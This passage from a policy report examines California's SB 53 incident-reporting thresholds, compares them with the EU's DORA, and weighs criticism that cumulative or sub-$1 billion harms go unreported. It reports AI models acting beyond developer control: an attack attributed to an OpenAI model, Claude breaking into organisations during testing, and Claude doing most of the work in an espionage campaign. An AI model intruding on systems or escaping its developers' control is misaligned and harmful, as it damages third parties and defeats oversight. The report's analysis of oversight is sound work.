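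The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents starting January 1, 2027, so the first was not yet due in November 2026. The summary will anonymise and combine incidents, so it may show how many reports the office reviewed without identifying the developers or explaining what happened.

### The criticism that the figures are too high

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack could be very significant without causing $1 billion in damage. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Both statements can be true, and the disagreement is about how serious an incident should be before a company must report it to the state.

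*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism in more detail. It argues that SB 53's numerical thresholds would not cover a data breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm. It also objects that the law applies to each incident separately and so does not cover harms that accumulate, such as those from the wave of non-consensual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, when users generated about 6,700 images an hour at the peak.

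Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer incidents at financial firms. DORA uses several measures of severity, including:

- more than 10 percent of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in at least two EU countries;
- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

If Hugging Face were a European bank, the attack would probably have passed DORA's duration test. DORA's financial threshold of €100,000 is roughly a ten-thousandth of SB 53's $1 billion, but it helps decide which incidents a firm must report, while SB 53's mainly defines the risks a developer must plan for. If California used €100,000 for planning, developers would have to prepare for a vast number of ordinary accidents and crimes, and the industry's objection would be correct. The state could avoid this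 by lowering the threshold for reports without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

The paper gives only modest support for changing California's SB 53. It tests its own eight criteria on ten incidents but does not run the same test on the law. The criteria would have escalated five incidents, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The paper's criticism of SB 53 is based on a reading of the law's text, and the breach affecting 10,000 people is hypothetical.

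Lower figures also wouldn't have made the Hugging Face attack reportable as a loss of control, because it caused no known injury. The property-damage trigger that legislators cut from the July 2025 draft might have made it reportable. Copied data and compromised servers may not count as damaged property, but OpenAI would have had to consider whether they did.

A rule based on what the model did would suit this case better. Gomez and colleagues would escalate any loss of developer control, even if no one was harmed, much as the World Health Organization requires countries to report every case of smallpox. OpenAI has also proposed a rule based on conduct. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information.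 OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the duty the company now proposes would apply even when damage is well below $1 billion.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's reporting duty did not depend on anyone being hurt. But the attack would not have counted as critical harm unless it cost at least $500 million.

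A harm below SB 53's thresholds can still lead to a lawsuit. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, claiming that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. The court has not yet decided whether the claims are sound, but a higher threshold in SB 53 would not have prevented the suit. The gap that Bauer-Kahan described therefore mainly affects what the state learns and how soon. Two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

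### One year of evidence

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how often catastrophes will happen. If they occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−*r*). That chance is about 82 percent at a rate of one catastrophe every five years, and still about 37 percent at one a year. The first year of SB 53 is therefore consistent with either a negligible danger or a serious one.

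The public record of incidents is also incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents voluntarily, and the lack of disclosures from other developers doesn't show that their models behaved better. Victims may not know about an incident either. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them.

It can be hard to establish that criminals used an AI model. In July, attackers broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night. Guru told the August hearing that there was no known use of AI in those attacks. At the same hearing, a scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory discussed attacks on water infrastructure and cited an industry report that attackers had used frontier models to plan damage to control systems. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks expected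 it to be very difficult to identify which attacks had come from a frontier model.

Most of the disclosed incidents happened during testing, so they don't show how often released models would cause similar trouble with their normal safeguards on. They also involved no human attacker, and deliberate misuse can look quite different. Guru described a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated in September 2025, in which Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 organisations. If the humans' share of the work counts as meaningful oversight, a similar campaign today would fall outside SB 53's cyberattack pathway, even if it did billions of dollars of damage.

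Incident records also can't show whether the definition wastes developers' time, because developers have to assess the risks it covers even in a year when nothing goes wrong. Their published safety frameworks would be better evidence. A framework that discussed coach crashes and refinery fires at length would support the industry's objection far more than any incident from 2026 does.
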